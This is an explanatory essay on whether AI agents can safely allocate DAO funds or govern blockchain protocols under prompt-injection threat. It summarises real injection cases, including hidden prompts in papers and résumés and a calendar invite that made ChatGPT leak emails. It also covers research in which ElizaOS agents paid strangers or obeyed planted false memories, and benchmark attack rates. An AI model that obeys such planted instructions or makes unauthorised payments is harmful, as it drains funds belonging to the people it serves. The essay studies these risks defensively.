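# Can AI Systems Safely Allocate Funds or Govern Blockchain Protocols When Adversaries Can Inject Instructions?

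## What would it mean for an AI to allocate funds or govern a protocol?

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group of people who hold money in common and vote on how to use it, with software carrying out the result. The sums can be large. In March 2025, holders of UNI, the voting token of the trading service Uniswap, approved $165.5 million in new funding for one foundation, according to The Block's *UNI token holders approve $165.5 million in new foundation funding* (2025). These decisions require a lot of reading, and some DAOs want to give part of the work to language models, AI systems that produce text and increasingly act through other software. The models would award grants, manage the common funds or vote on rule changes. Critics, the best known being Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, argue that anyone who wants the money will plant instructions in whatever the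 model reads. Judging this objection requires knowing how a DAO pays out money and how a language model takes in text.

### Blockchains, tokens and treasuries

A blockchain is a database that many computers keep copies of and no single company runs. Entries are added in blocks, each with a cryptographic link to the ones before it. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) explains that to change an old entry in Bitcoin, a forger would have to redo the computing work behind its block and every later one, faster than everyone else adds new blocks. A token is a kind of entry that records who owns how many units, with code that governs transfers. Tokens trade on markets, so they have a price, and many also carry votes.

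Bitcoin's ledger mostly records payments. Ethereum, which started in 2015, added smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that hold assets and execute automatically when their conditions are met. A DAO's treasury is the pool of assets it can spend, and it normally sits in smart contracts. The DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, had $125 million in its treasury in June 2026, excluding its own token, ARB, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Bi-Annual Progress Update H1 2026* (2026).

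Allocating funds means paying out of the treasury. Governing a protocol means changing its contracts or the numbers in them, which can shift just as much money without a grant to anyone. For example, Uniswap lets people swap tokens through smart contracts, and in its second version, the people who supplied those tokens kept the entire 0.3% trading fee. Under a proposal on the Uniswap Foundation's voting site, they would keep 0.25% and the protocol would get the other 0.05%. UNI holders passed the proposal in December 2025. The Block reported in *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025) that 100 million UNI would be destroyed after a two-day wait.

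### From forum post to payment

In early 2026, about 6,000 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) sat idle in Arbitrum's treasury. On 23 March, Entropy, a firm that advises the Arbitrum DAO, opened a forum discussion about moving 5,000 ETH into a managed portfolio. Commenters did not want to leave a large remainder idle, so on 31 March Entropy raised the amount to 6,000 ETH, worth about $13.2 million at the price it assumed. Tally, a website where token holders vote, records this history in *Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* (2026).

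The Arbitrum Foundation's official rules, *The lifecycle and anatomy of an Arbitrum Improvement Proposal (AIP)*, call for at least a week of discussion, followed by a week-long, non-binding poll called the "temperature check", which has no minimum turnout. Both steps are optional, though voters may hold it against a proposer who skips the poll. To submit a proposal for the binding vote that follows, a proposer must hold or represent a million votes. Three days after submission, the contract records how many tokens each holder has, and voting then runs for fourteen days. Holders who do not want to follow every proposal can assign their votes to a delegate, which can be a person or a program. A spending proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against and reaches its quorum, or minimum turnout. The quorum is 40% of all delegated tokens, but never less than 100 million ARB or more than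 300 million, and only votes in favour and abstentions count towards it.

Entropy's proposal finished with 193.92 million votes for and 0.27 million against, so turnout was the only real obstacle. The rules extend voting by two days when a proposal reaches quorum within the last two days, and Tally shows such an extension on 6 May, a day before the scheduled close.

Then came the timelock, a compulsory delay between approval and execution. On Arbitrum it lasts three days for spending and eight for software upgrades, so that people who dislike a decision can withdraw their funds before it takes effect. The proposal entered the queue at 2.30 pm on 8 May, five minutes after voting closed, and executed at 2.35 pm on 11 May. The process had taken 49 days. In Uniswap's *Governance Process* the minimum is 23 days, and after a two-day timelock anybody at all may trigger execution. There is no treasurer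 who could decline to sign. (There need not be a timelock either: OpenZeppelin, which publishes standard governance contracts, supplies it as an extension.)

Two short transfer instructions executed on 11 May. The long argument about yields and benchmarks that came with them was meant for the voters and had no effect on the contract, which does not process prose. Any AI that votes, or advises people who vote, will have to read such arguments.

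Some votes only record an agreement. The DAO behind ENS, a naming service on Ethereum, separates these "social" proposals, which no contract can enforce, from executable ones. But when a vote does move money, the transfer is usually permanent. The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts a request to an ordinary web service, where an error does little harm and the request can be repeated or undone, with a blockchain transaction, where an error can mean permanent loss. One famous theft was reversed. In 2016 a hacker exploited a bug in the contract of The DAO, an early investment fund, and took so much that the theft threatened Ethereum as a whole. Most of the community agreed to rewrite the ledger and return the money. A minority refused, and as Ballandies and colleagues recount, its version of the ledger survives as Ethereum Classic. Smaller victims cannot expect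 a whole network to rewrite its ledger for them.

### How a language model acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs software around it, and engineers call the combination an agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an agent as a loop in which the software prompts the model, processes the output (perhaps by calling a function the output names), and puts the result into the next prompt.

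Suppose a DAO sets up such an agent to handle grants. The software sends the model a text containing the DAO's standing instructions (what the programme funds, how to score applications, and when to pay), followed by an application. The model responds by requesting a tool, perhaps one that opens the applicant's website. The software runs the tool, appends the result to the text, and sends it all back to the model. After a few rounds, the model may output a request to use the wallet, a tool that manages cryptographic keys and signs transactions with them, and the software then turns that text into a payment.

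Everything in this loop reaches the model as one stream of text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares the danger to an older attack on databases. For years attackers typed database commands into web forms, and careless websites ran them. Developers fixed this by passing the form's contents to the database separately, as data, so that the database could never run them as commands. Language models have no such separate channel. A model predicts the next fragment of text (called a token, but unrelated to crypto tokens) from all the text so far, including both the DAO's rules and the applicant's website. Developers can mark outside material as data, or train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, but the underlying mechanism still does not separate data from instructions.

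### Injection, jailbreaks and ordinary cheating

Prompt injection is text that an adversary places in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. In direct injection, the adversary is the system's own user. For example, an applicant being interviewed by a DAO's chat assistant might type an instruction that overrides the scoring rules. Indirect injection comes through material that the model fetches or has to assess. The applicant might hide the instruction in the application document, or on a website that the agent will open, without ever chatting with the model. Indirect injection is the greater worry for grants because the model's job is to read documents from strangers who want money.

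A jailbreak makes a model drop the limits that its developer or operator set, as when an applicant coaxes the chat assistant into disclosing a rival's confidential budget. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* classes jailbreaking as a direct attack but adds that an indirect injection can contain a jailbreak. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, objected that an earlier edition wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. The distinction matters when an agent handles money. A treasury agent can pay the wrong person without breaking any prohibition, because its operator built it to pay people, and training a model to refuse harmful requests may not prevent such payments.

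Most of what DAOs read is honest persuasion, which can change a reader's opinion of an applicant but doesn't change the task a model performs, as an injection does. In May 2026, for example, the Arbitrum Foundation asked its DAO for $16 million, 1,740 ETH and 230 million ARB to fund another year of work, and supported the request with figures for growth in transactions and revenue. Several members wanted the money released in stages against measurable targets. One calculated that the $10.4 million in administrative costs came to $236,000 for each of 44 employees, and called that too expensive. Tally's *Continued Funding for the Arbitrum Foundation* (2026) shows that the request went to a binding vote on 8 June with the amounts unchanged, and Entropy's June report confirms that it passed.

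Exaggeration is a false claim about the world, such as an applicant reporting 50,000 users when it has 500. It can fool a person as easily as a model, and the remedy is to check the claim.

In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many. A grant applicant might open a hundred accounts to praise or fund her own project, and some grant schemes would reward her heavily for it. Quadratic funding, for example, is designed to amplify small donors. As Ballandies and colleagues describe it, a public funder matches donations according to the formula (Σ√cᵢ)², where cᵢ is the amount that donor i gave. One donor who gives $100 produces a score of 100. The formula includes no check that donors are real, so the same $100 split evenly among a hundred invented donors produces a score of 10,000.

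A thief who copies the private key from the server that runs the grants agent does not need to deceive the model. He can sign a payment to himself. As Algithami stresses, whoever holds the key on a blockchain controls the assets.

These categories overlap at the edges. An attacker can use an injection to steal a key if the agent can read its own key. An applicant who studies how a particular model scores applications, then inflates exactly the claims that raise the score, is doing something between exaggeration and injection, and no definition will separate the two cleanly. But the clear cases differ enough to need different defences. Verifying every applicant's identity, for example, does nothing about what their documents contain.

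### A ladder of delegated authority

The harm an injection can do depends on what the model's output can trigger. Algithami sorts existing systems on this basis into five patterns: read-only analysis, drafting transactions, delegated execution, agents that sign for themselves, and teams of agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only three levels of autonomy: assistive, semi-automatic and automatic. A vote doesn't fit naturally on either scale because it is more than advice but less than a payment, so a six-level scale works better for DAOs.

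| Rung | What the AI does | What a successful injection gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarises | Condenses proposals and debates for human voters | A slanted summary, which anyone who reads the original can catch |
| 2. Recommends | Scores applications or advises how to vote | A good score or a favourable opinion; people still decide |
| 3. Drafts | Prepares a transaction for people to approve | A wrong recipient or amount, if the approvers miss it |
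| 4. Votes | Casts one vote among many | The voting power behind that vote |
| 5. Acts within limits | Pays, or adjusts a parameter, inside bounds that it cannot change | Everything up to the limit, again and again until somebody stops it |
| 6. Decides alone | Moves funds or changes the protocol with no further check | The treasury, or control of the protocol |

An AI on any of the first five rungs has a bounded role. On the sixth it is a sole allocator.

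Arbitrum keeps its human adviser, Entropy, on the second rung. Under the terms of the 6,000 ETH transfer, Entropy may only suggest investments, an elected committee approves or rejects them, and the Arbitrum Foundation holds the money. The protection depends on the committee reviewing each suggestion. If a model were the adviser, and the committee stopped reading applications and paid whoever the model ranked first, the model would in effect be the sole allocator, even though the committee had never voted to give it that role.

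Drafting a transaction is more than clerical work, because most people find a transaction much harder to read than a recommendation. Uniswap tells proposers to run a tool called Seatbelt, which simulates the instructions attached to a proposal and shows what would change on the blockchain if it passed. Voters can then check whether the instructions that would be executed match the written description, which they couldn't do by reading the description alone.

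On the fourth rung, the damage depends on how many tokens the delegate votes with. A delegate with a million ARB would have supplied about 0.5% of the votes for Entropy's proposal, so hijacking that vote would not have changed the result. A delegate with tens of millions could decide a proposal that might otherwise miss its quorum. This arithmetic assumes that the other voters are independent. If many of them rely on the same model, a single planted text may change all their votes at once, which is an instance of what Algithami calls correlation risk.

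The fifth rung needs a rule that operates outside the model. Xia and colleagues write such a rule as a function that takes the agent, its proposed transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns either "allow" or "deny". Because the state is one of the inputs, the rule can include a spending limit that shrinks as the agent spends, or a permission that expires. If a contract computes the function, nothing in the model's input affects the answer. If an agent may pay out 10 ETH a day, and a committee that can switch it off reviews its payments every Monday, an attacker who controls the agent completely can take up to 70 ETH before the committee meets.

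### What "safely" means

Nobody can currently guarantee that a language model will resist deception. Engineers can prove that a simple rule-based bot meets its specification, but Xia and colleagues point out that current proof methods cannot do the same for a language model of even 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully fixed the way injection attacks on databases were, and suggests that a language model may not belong in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. NIST describes systems designed on the assumption that a model will produce malicious output once malicious people can reach it.

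"Safely" therefore means that the DAO knows the most it can lose when the model is deceived, and has accepted that loss beforehand. It does not require that the model never be deceived. David C suggests finding the maximum loss by working out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For the agent with a daily limit, that is 70 ETH. For a sole allocator in charge of Arbitrum's treasury, it would be $125 million plus all the ARB. That maximum is also known, but token holders would be unlikely to accept it.

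The possible loss from a protocol change is harder to estimate. A bad fee or software upgrade can affect users' deposits in the contracts, which may exceed the treasury, so a limit on payments does little to bound the loss. That limit also depends on the contract that enforces it. The DAO lost funds in 2016 because of a contract bug, with no AI involved.

An allocator that is safe in this sense can still choose badly. An agent that spends its 70 ETH every week on worthless projects, with no attacker involved, stays within its ceiling. Whether it chooses better or worse than the people it replaces is a separate question.

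## Why do critics say that an AI treasurer will be manipulated?

On 12 September 2025 Eito Miyamura, founder of the security firm EdisonWatch, published a demonstration in which a calendar invitation made ChatGPT leak private emails. OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to Gmail a month before. According to Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails*, the attacker needs only the victim's email address to send an invitation containing instructions. When the victim next asks ChatGPT for help with something, it reads the invitation, follows the instructions and searches the victim's mail for sensitive details. Calendars accept entries from strangers, and ChatGPT treated this one as if its own user had written it. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails* reports that the new tool connections could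 also reach payment services.

Buterin replied the next day in a post reproduced in ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025). He cited this weakness as a reason why "naive 'AI governance' is a bad idea". If an AI allocates funding, he wrote, "people WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they can. What he calls a jailbreak would usually be an indirect injection. He recommended info finance instead, in this case a market of competing models whose verdicts a human jury spot-checks.

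### AI as the rules of the game

Buterin objects to only some uses of AI on a blockchain. In a January 2024 essay on his website, *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*, he sorted the uses by the role the AI plays in a "game", meaning a system such as a market or a vote where people respond to incentives. An AI can be a player, like a bot that trades on an exchange. It can be an interface that tells users what a transaction would do or warns them of a scam. It can be part of the rules, so that a contract or a DAO acts on the model's judgement. Or it can be the objective, when people use a blockchain to build and run an AI that no single company controls. He considered AI most viable as a player and urged the most caution about making it part of the rules.

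Critics object more to an AI treasurer than to a trading bot partly because of who bears the loss when the model is deceived. When somebody deceives a trading bot, its owner loses money and the exchange works as before. An AI treasurer is part of the rules, so everyone who depends on those rules bears the loss.

Buterin saw problems with both publishing and hiding an AI model that is built into a DAO's rules. If the DAO publishes the model, as blockchain users generally expect of code that controls their money, an attacker can download a copy, privately test thousands of versions of an application, and submit one that works. If the DAO keeps the model secret, only the operator can tell whether it is running the promised model or picking winners by hand. Members then have to trust the operator, which most of them joined a DAO to avoid.

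Cryptography offers a partial solution. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the model in advance and supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each decision. The proof lets anyone verify that the model with that fingerprint produced this score from this application, without disclosing the model. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, and Buterin listed this overhead among the main obstacles. Even without this overhead, the proof would establish only that the right model ran, so it would still be valid if an injection in the application had manipulated the score.

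Attackers can still rehearse against a secret model by watching its decisions or practising on a similar model. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) raised the scores that AI reviewers gave to scientific papers by rewording their abstracts, and the method worked without knowing which model was reviewing.

Buterin has kept looking for safer ways to combine AI and blockchains. ForkLog (2026) reported a February 2026 update to the essay that stressed human freedom and security. Buterin also proposed personal voting agents that year, which are models that each vote on behalf of one person.

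### Do people really plant instructions?

Buterin's capitalised "WILL" predicted how people would behave, and there was already some evidence for it in academic publishing. Journals and conferences choose papers by having other researchers review them, and some reviewers had begun passing submissions to chatbots. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 papers on arXiv, a public archive of research, that contained hidden instructions for language models to praise them. Most came from computer science departments at 14 universities in eight countries, according to The Decoder.

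Lin (2025) ran similar searches for *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* and found 18 hidden texts. Ten were instructions to give a positive review, three were instructions to recommend acceptance, and two combined both. The other three were outlines for the whole review, including the trivial weaknesses it should admit. Many had almost the same wording, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. Some people defended the texts as traps for reviewers who were breaking the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would not need to favour the author.

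Lin treats 18 as a lower bound because an author can plant text in the version that reviewers see and delete it before publication. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports a later case in which Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found a hidden instruction inside a figure in a preprint (a version posted outside the journal). The journal's version did not contain the instruction.

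The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, learned of the practice only after they had chosen the papers for 2025, and then found "a handful" of cases among the accepted ones. In a statement added to the conference's *Publication Ethics* page, they called the practice scientific misconduct, even though they had forbidden reviewers to use language models. They noted that offering a reviewer a bribe is also misconduct, whether or not the reviewer may accept it. They reported the authors to the conference's board but let the papers stand, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably made their travel arrangements.

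Later penalties were harsher. One author told the Blog of the APA that a major conference had rejected a paper over a hidden prompt before any reviewer saw it, although the conference's policies did not explicitly mention such prompts (*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, 2025). *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) notes that the 2026 policy of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, classes hidden prompts as research misconduct. In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an article by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China, who had confirmed hiding an instruction in their revised manuscript. The corresponding author agreed to the retraction, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*.

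ICML also used the technique on its reviewers. It hid an instruction in every 2026 submission telling language models to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in any review they wrote. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models, and that ICML rejected 497 papers as a result. NeurIPS planted similar text the same year. One of its reviewers, Sören Auer, told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he had at first rejected a paper because he assumed its authors had planted the text.

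Job applicants have also hidden text in their résumés to influence screening software. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found such text in 2,030 of 196,682 real résumés, about 1%. More than nine in ten of these hid only skills, qualifications or experience, with no instructions, and some dated from 2019, when the likely target was keyword search. Based on the shares given for each of the study's two datasets, roughly 140 résumés contained instructions, or one in 1,400. The study did not measure whether the hidden text helped any of the applicants.

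Businesses and litigants have also used prompt injection. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (2026) reports that Microsoft found 31 companies hiding injections in website buttons that offered AI summaries. In July 2026, a man suing a surgical practice in Connecticut hid text in a court motion, addressed to any AI that might process it. He was later sanctioned.

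So most people do not try, and Buterin exaggerated if he meant that they would. But the academics stood to gain only one publication, and their reviewers might not have used a model at all. When a DAO announces an AI treasurer, attackers know that a model will be used and that they could gain money. It does not take many of them to empty a treasury.

### The argument in five premises

Buterin's case against an AI that decides alone can be set out as follows:

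1. The people who want the money write much of the text that the AI judges.
2. The AI cannot reliably tell an instruction from the material it has to judge.
3. Attempts are cheap, repeatable and open to anyone.
4. The prize grows with the treasury.
5. Payment is automatic and irreversible.

If all five are true, someone will eventually manipulate the AI into paying out money that the DAO can't recover.

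**Claimants write the text.** A DAO could avoid this by collecting the evidence itself. For example, a programme that rewards useful software could count transactions and fees on the blockchain and never read the applicant's own account of its success. Applicants can't put instructions in a column of numbers, though they can still commit fraud by generating fake transactions from a hundred accounts. A DAO that weighs only numbers could often use a formula instead of a language model, since the reason to use a language model is to read prose. The premise therefore holds for grants and for votes on written proposals, but not for an AI that sets a trading fee from market data alone. The argument doesn't apply to such an AI even on the top rung of the ladder, where nobody checks its decisions, although traders might still distort the data it uses.

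**The AI cannot reliably separate instructions from the material it reads.** Models can be made to resist hidden prompts, which made no difference when Lin explicitly asked a model for critical comments. But shortly before ICML's 2026 deadline, Agarwal and colleagues found that most leading models followed the organisers' hidden text more than 80% of the time. Careful testing is needed to establish how often attacks succeed on current models, but the critics' premise requires only a rate above zero, because the attacker can try again.

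Even a filter that removed every instruction from a grant application would not stop manipulation through wording alone. Gal's reworded abstracts contained no instructions, left the science unchanged and were hard to distinguish from ordinary editing. His strongest method succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI had first recommended rejection. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's ratings by 1.31 points on a ten-point scale and GPT 5.4 Mini's by 0.88.

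The weakness may also be worst when a decision is close. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which models drafted a consensus statement from many people's opinions. Participants could plant text that amplified one view or erased another, and the models were especially vulnerable when agreement and disagreement were finely balanced. A combination of defences reduced the problem substantially. In a DAO, a slanted summary or a hijacked vote matters most when the debate is evenly split. Every rung of the ladder is exposed to manipulation, because a model that only summarises a proposal reads the same text as one that pays out on it.

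**Attempts are cheap, repeatable and open to anyone.** Gal's method took about five minutes and cost about $1 for a ten-page paper. If attempts succeed independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An AI treasurer that resists 99% of attempts would therefore have a 63% chance of being manipulated at least once in a hundred attempts, and a 95% chance in three hundred. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that fails once will probably fail again, but an attacker can vary the text. An attacker who has a copy of the model can run these attempts on his own computer.

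Penalties might deter some manipulation. In the longer of the two résumé datasets, the share with hidden content fell from about 1.2% in 2024 to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants had grown wary of being caught. A DAO could also demand a deposit, verify identities and ban offenders. But job applicants and academics use their own names and have careers to protect, while a DAO applicant may be using a new pseudonym. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 works and records on AI and peer review, also reports little direct evidence of how people adapt once such rules exist.

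Limiting who can write to the AI is a stronger answer. On Arbitrum, a proposer must hold or represent a million votes, so a voting agent that read only formal proposals would face few potential attackers. If it also read the forum discussion, it would face many more. A grants programme can accept applications only by invitation, but then it would miss good projects from people it doesn't know.

**The prize grows with the treasury.** Ignoring penalties, an attempt to manipulate the AI is worthwhile when the prize multiplied by the chance of success exceeds the cost. If an attempt costs $1 and the prize is a $50,000 grant, the attacker breaks even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. If the prize is the $125 million in Arbitrum's treasury, the break-even chance is one in 125 million, a failure rate too low for any test to show that a model achieves it.

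The weak point in this argument is that an attacker can take only what the AI can release before somebody stops it. A DAO with $125 million can limit an agent to spending 10 ETH a day, worth about $22,000 at the price Entropy assumed for its transfer. That limit would do little to discourage attackers, since even a one in 22,000 chance of success would justify a $1 attempt, but it would stop the loss from growing with the treasury. A DAO with a large treasury could also pay for better defences, but its defenders would have to stop every attempt.

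**Payment is automatic and irreversible.** A timelock, such as Arbitrum's three-day delay on spending, saves the money only if somebody notices the theft in time and has the power to cancel the payment. If somebody has that power, the AI no longer decides alone. Noticing may also take longer than three days. ICML discovered hidden prompts in papers it had already accepted, and Taylor & Francis acted only after publication. A publisher can still retract an article at that point, but a DAO could not reverse the payment.

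### Where the argument stops

All five premises apply to an AI that reads what claimants write and pays them with no further check. The objections do not add up to a defence of that kind of sole allocator. The only ones that clearly work rely on changes, such as limiting the payments or letting people cancel them, that would make the AI no longer that kind of allocator.

At least one of the argument's premises is false for an AI in a bounded role. On the first three rungs of the ladder, a person still has to act before any money moves. On the next two, an attacker can gain only the agent's votes or the funds within its spending limit. These systems will sometimes be deceived, for the same reasons as an AI treasurer, but that doesn't mean the DAO will lose its treasury. To extend the argument to them, a critic must also assume that the check on the AI will fail.

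ICML's experience gives that premise some support for checks that depend on people. Its 506 offenders had promised to review without a language model, and 51 of them used one in more than half of their reviews. The method probably caught only careless people who pasted a model's output straight into the form, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. Still, it flagged only about 1% of all reviews, which is far from proof that human review generally fails. A five-member grants committee that decides by majority can tolerate one member who lets a chatbot do the reading, but the risk is greater if three members do so, particularly if they all use the same chatbot.

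## How often do injected instructions work on current models?

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reported the first systematic test of injection on blockchain agents. The test used ElizaOS, a free framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency, post on social media and answer questions. Bots built with ElizaOS held more than $25 million at the time.

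Patlan and colleagues define an agent's context as everything it reads before acting, and split it into four parts, written c = (p, d, k, h). The prompt, p, is the user's request. External data, d, includes web pages, prices and other people's posts. Knowledge, k, is the fixed material the developer supplied, and memory, h, is the record of earlier conversations and actions. The model uses this context to assign a probability to each possible series of actions, and the agent takes the most probable one. An attacker succeeds by changing the context so that the series of actions they want becomes the most probable.

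Planting text in p is direct injection, planting it in d is indirect injection, and planting it in h is what Patlan and colleagues call memory injection. An attacker can inject memory by breaking into the database where the agent stores its history, or by sending the agent a message that it stores and later reads as part of its own history.

### A payment to a stranger

The researchers gave an ElizaOS agent an Ethereum wallet and an X account, and set it to post and answer replies. One reply asked it to transfer 0.001 ETH. The agent did so on a test network, where ETH has no value, and then sent the researchers real ETH when they repeated the request on Ethereum's main network.

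ElizaOS kept the wallet's private key away from the model, so the model could not leak it. But the model decided when to use the wallet, and it treated a stranger's reply as if the wallet's owner had written it.

The researchers stopped this attack by marking replies as outside data and telling the model to take no instructions from them. But if the owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel, the agent had a similar payment in its memory, and neither this defence nor any other prompt-based defence they tried on X stopped the stranger's request.

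ElizaOS also kept a single memory for all its users and platforms. The researchers planted a false record through the chat service Discord, where the agent's visible reply answered only a harmless question about flowers. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the test money to the researchers' address. A grants agent that remembers its conversations with every applicant would have the same weakness, because one applicant could plant a false record about another.

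### CrAIBench

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a collection of simulated blockchain tasks, to measure how often such attacks work. It has 135 tasks, most of which take several steps, such as checking a price and then placing an order, and 564 attacks on them. It also has 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks. The tasks involve transfers, trading, or DAOs and NFTs (tokens that represent unique items). In the DAO tasks, the agent submits proposals and votes, and an attack might try to change its vote to an abstention. The attack success rate counts only cases where the agent did what the attacker wanted.

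The main tests used GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose developers have since released several newer generations. Each tested model ran under three sets of standing instructions: a default set, one that warned against harmful instructions in memory or tool results, and one that required the user's confirmation before any financial transaction. All three sets marked retrieved text as data.

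The success rate of indirect injection fell to nearly zero on Sonnet 3.7, and the two sets of protective instructions reduced it substantially across the four models. Memory injection still worked 55.1% of the time on the most advanced model. The protective instructions helped least in the DAO and NFT tasks, where the false memories looked most like something the user might want. In those tasks, agents often acted without confirmation even when their instructions required it.

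Further training stopped memory attacks much better than protective instructions, which alone stopped only about 30% of them. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with memory attacks added and 3,000 ordinary requests. On single-step tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model did its task correctly despite the attack in 85.1% of cases, up from 44.6%. However, the researchers trained and tested the model on the same general type of attack, so the result is weak evidence of how well the training would work against new types.

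CrAIBench measured the 55.1% success rate after putting false records directly into the agent's memory. The chance that a whole attack succeeds is 55.1% multiplied by the chance of getting a false record into memory, which CrAIBench did not measure. That probability could be close to zero for an agent that starts each application with an empty memory.

### Rates in late 2026

AI companies now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Many of these results come from a benchmark by Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers. Gray Swan also runs the Arena, where more than 23,000 people compete to break models with jailbreaks and injections, and turns their findings into tests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) drew on a large public competition in indirect injection, with a team that included staff from Gray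 Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government institutes that test AI.

The version of the benchmark in Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The card gives an attacker's chance of succeeding on one attempt and of succeeding at least once in 15. The security expert Schneier (2026) quotes the card's results for several companies' models in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

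In December, Gray Swan began publishing its own comparison of models, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two Google models did best, with Anthropic's close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also gives a figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Published | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
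|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | July 2026 | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | | 94.3% |

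The July and December tests may have used different attacks, so the small gap between Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon means little. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large for different attacks to explain. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, but it also does private work for the AI companies.

The two worst results in the table belong to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and iAfrica reports that open models were generally easier to manipulate. This is a drawback for DAOs that want a model their members can inspect. These two models are far less resistant to injection than the best closed models.

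In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed more often against indirect injection, through material such as emails, web pages and files, than against direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results from an August update to the GPT-5.6 card. Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. For indirect injection, the average failure rate was 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna, the best of the three GPT-5.6 models. The indirect rate is the relevant one for a grants agent. The two sets of tests used different attacks, so the ratio between their failure rates is only a rough guide.

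Google's safety report on Gemini 4 also covers injection. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi calls the model's resistance to injection "world class", but complains that he often could not tell what the report's scores meant. The Gray Swan result supports his assessment of the model's resistance.

Newer models do not improve on every measure. OpenAI reported in its November card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol that resistance to jailbreaks worsened during development, so it adjusted what the models refuse. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this partly fixed the problem.

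### The same model in different settings

The success rate of injected instructions against the same model can vary greatly with the software it is using. VentureBeat found an extreme case in Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed on all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking (writing out its reasoning before acting), a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

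Web browsing has been a particular weakness. VentureBeat, citing the May system card for Opus 4.8, reports that 31.5% of injection attempts against the model in a browser succeeded without extra safeguards. That is about sixty times its single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. The Space Lab gives a browser rate of 3.7% for Opus 5, two months later.

Safeguards around the model reduced these figures further. Anthropic's software checks what the model reads for signs of injection, and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before the model takes them. With these safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios.

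Zero successes in 129 scenarios is good evidence that the rate is low, but not that it is zero. If attacks worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find none about one time in twenty. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software. A DAO that connected the same model to a wallet through ElizaOS would need to supply equivalent safeguards and test them itself.

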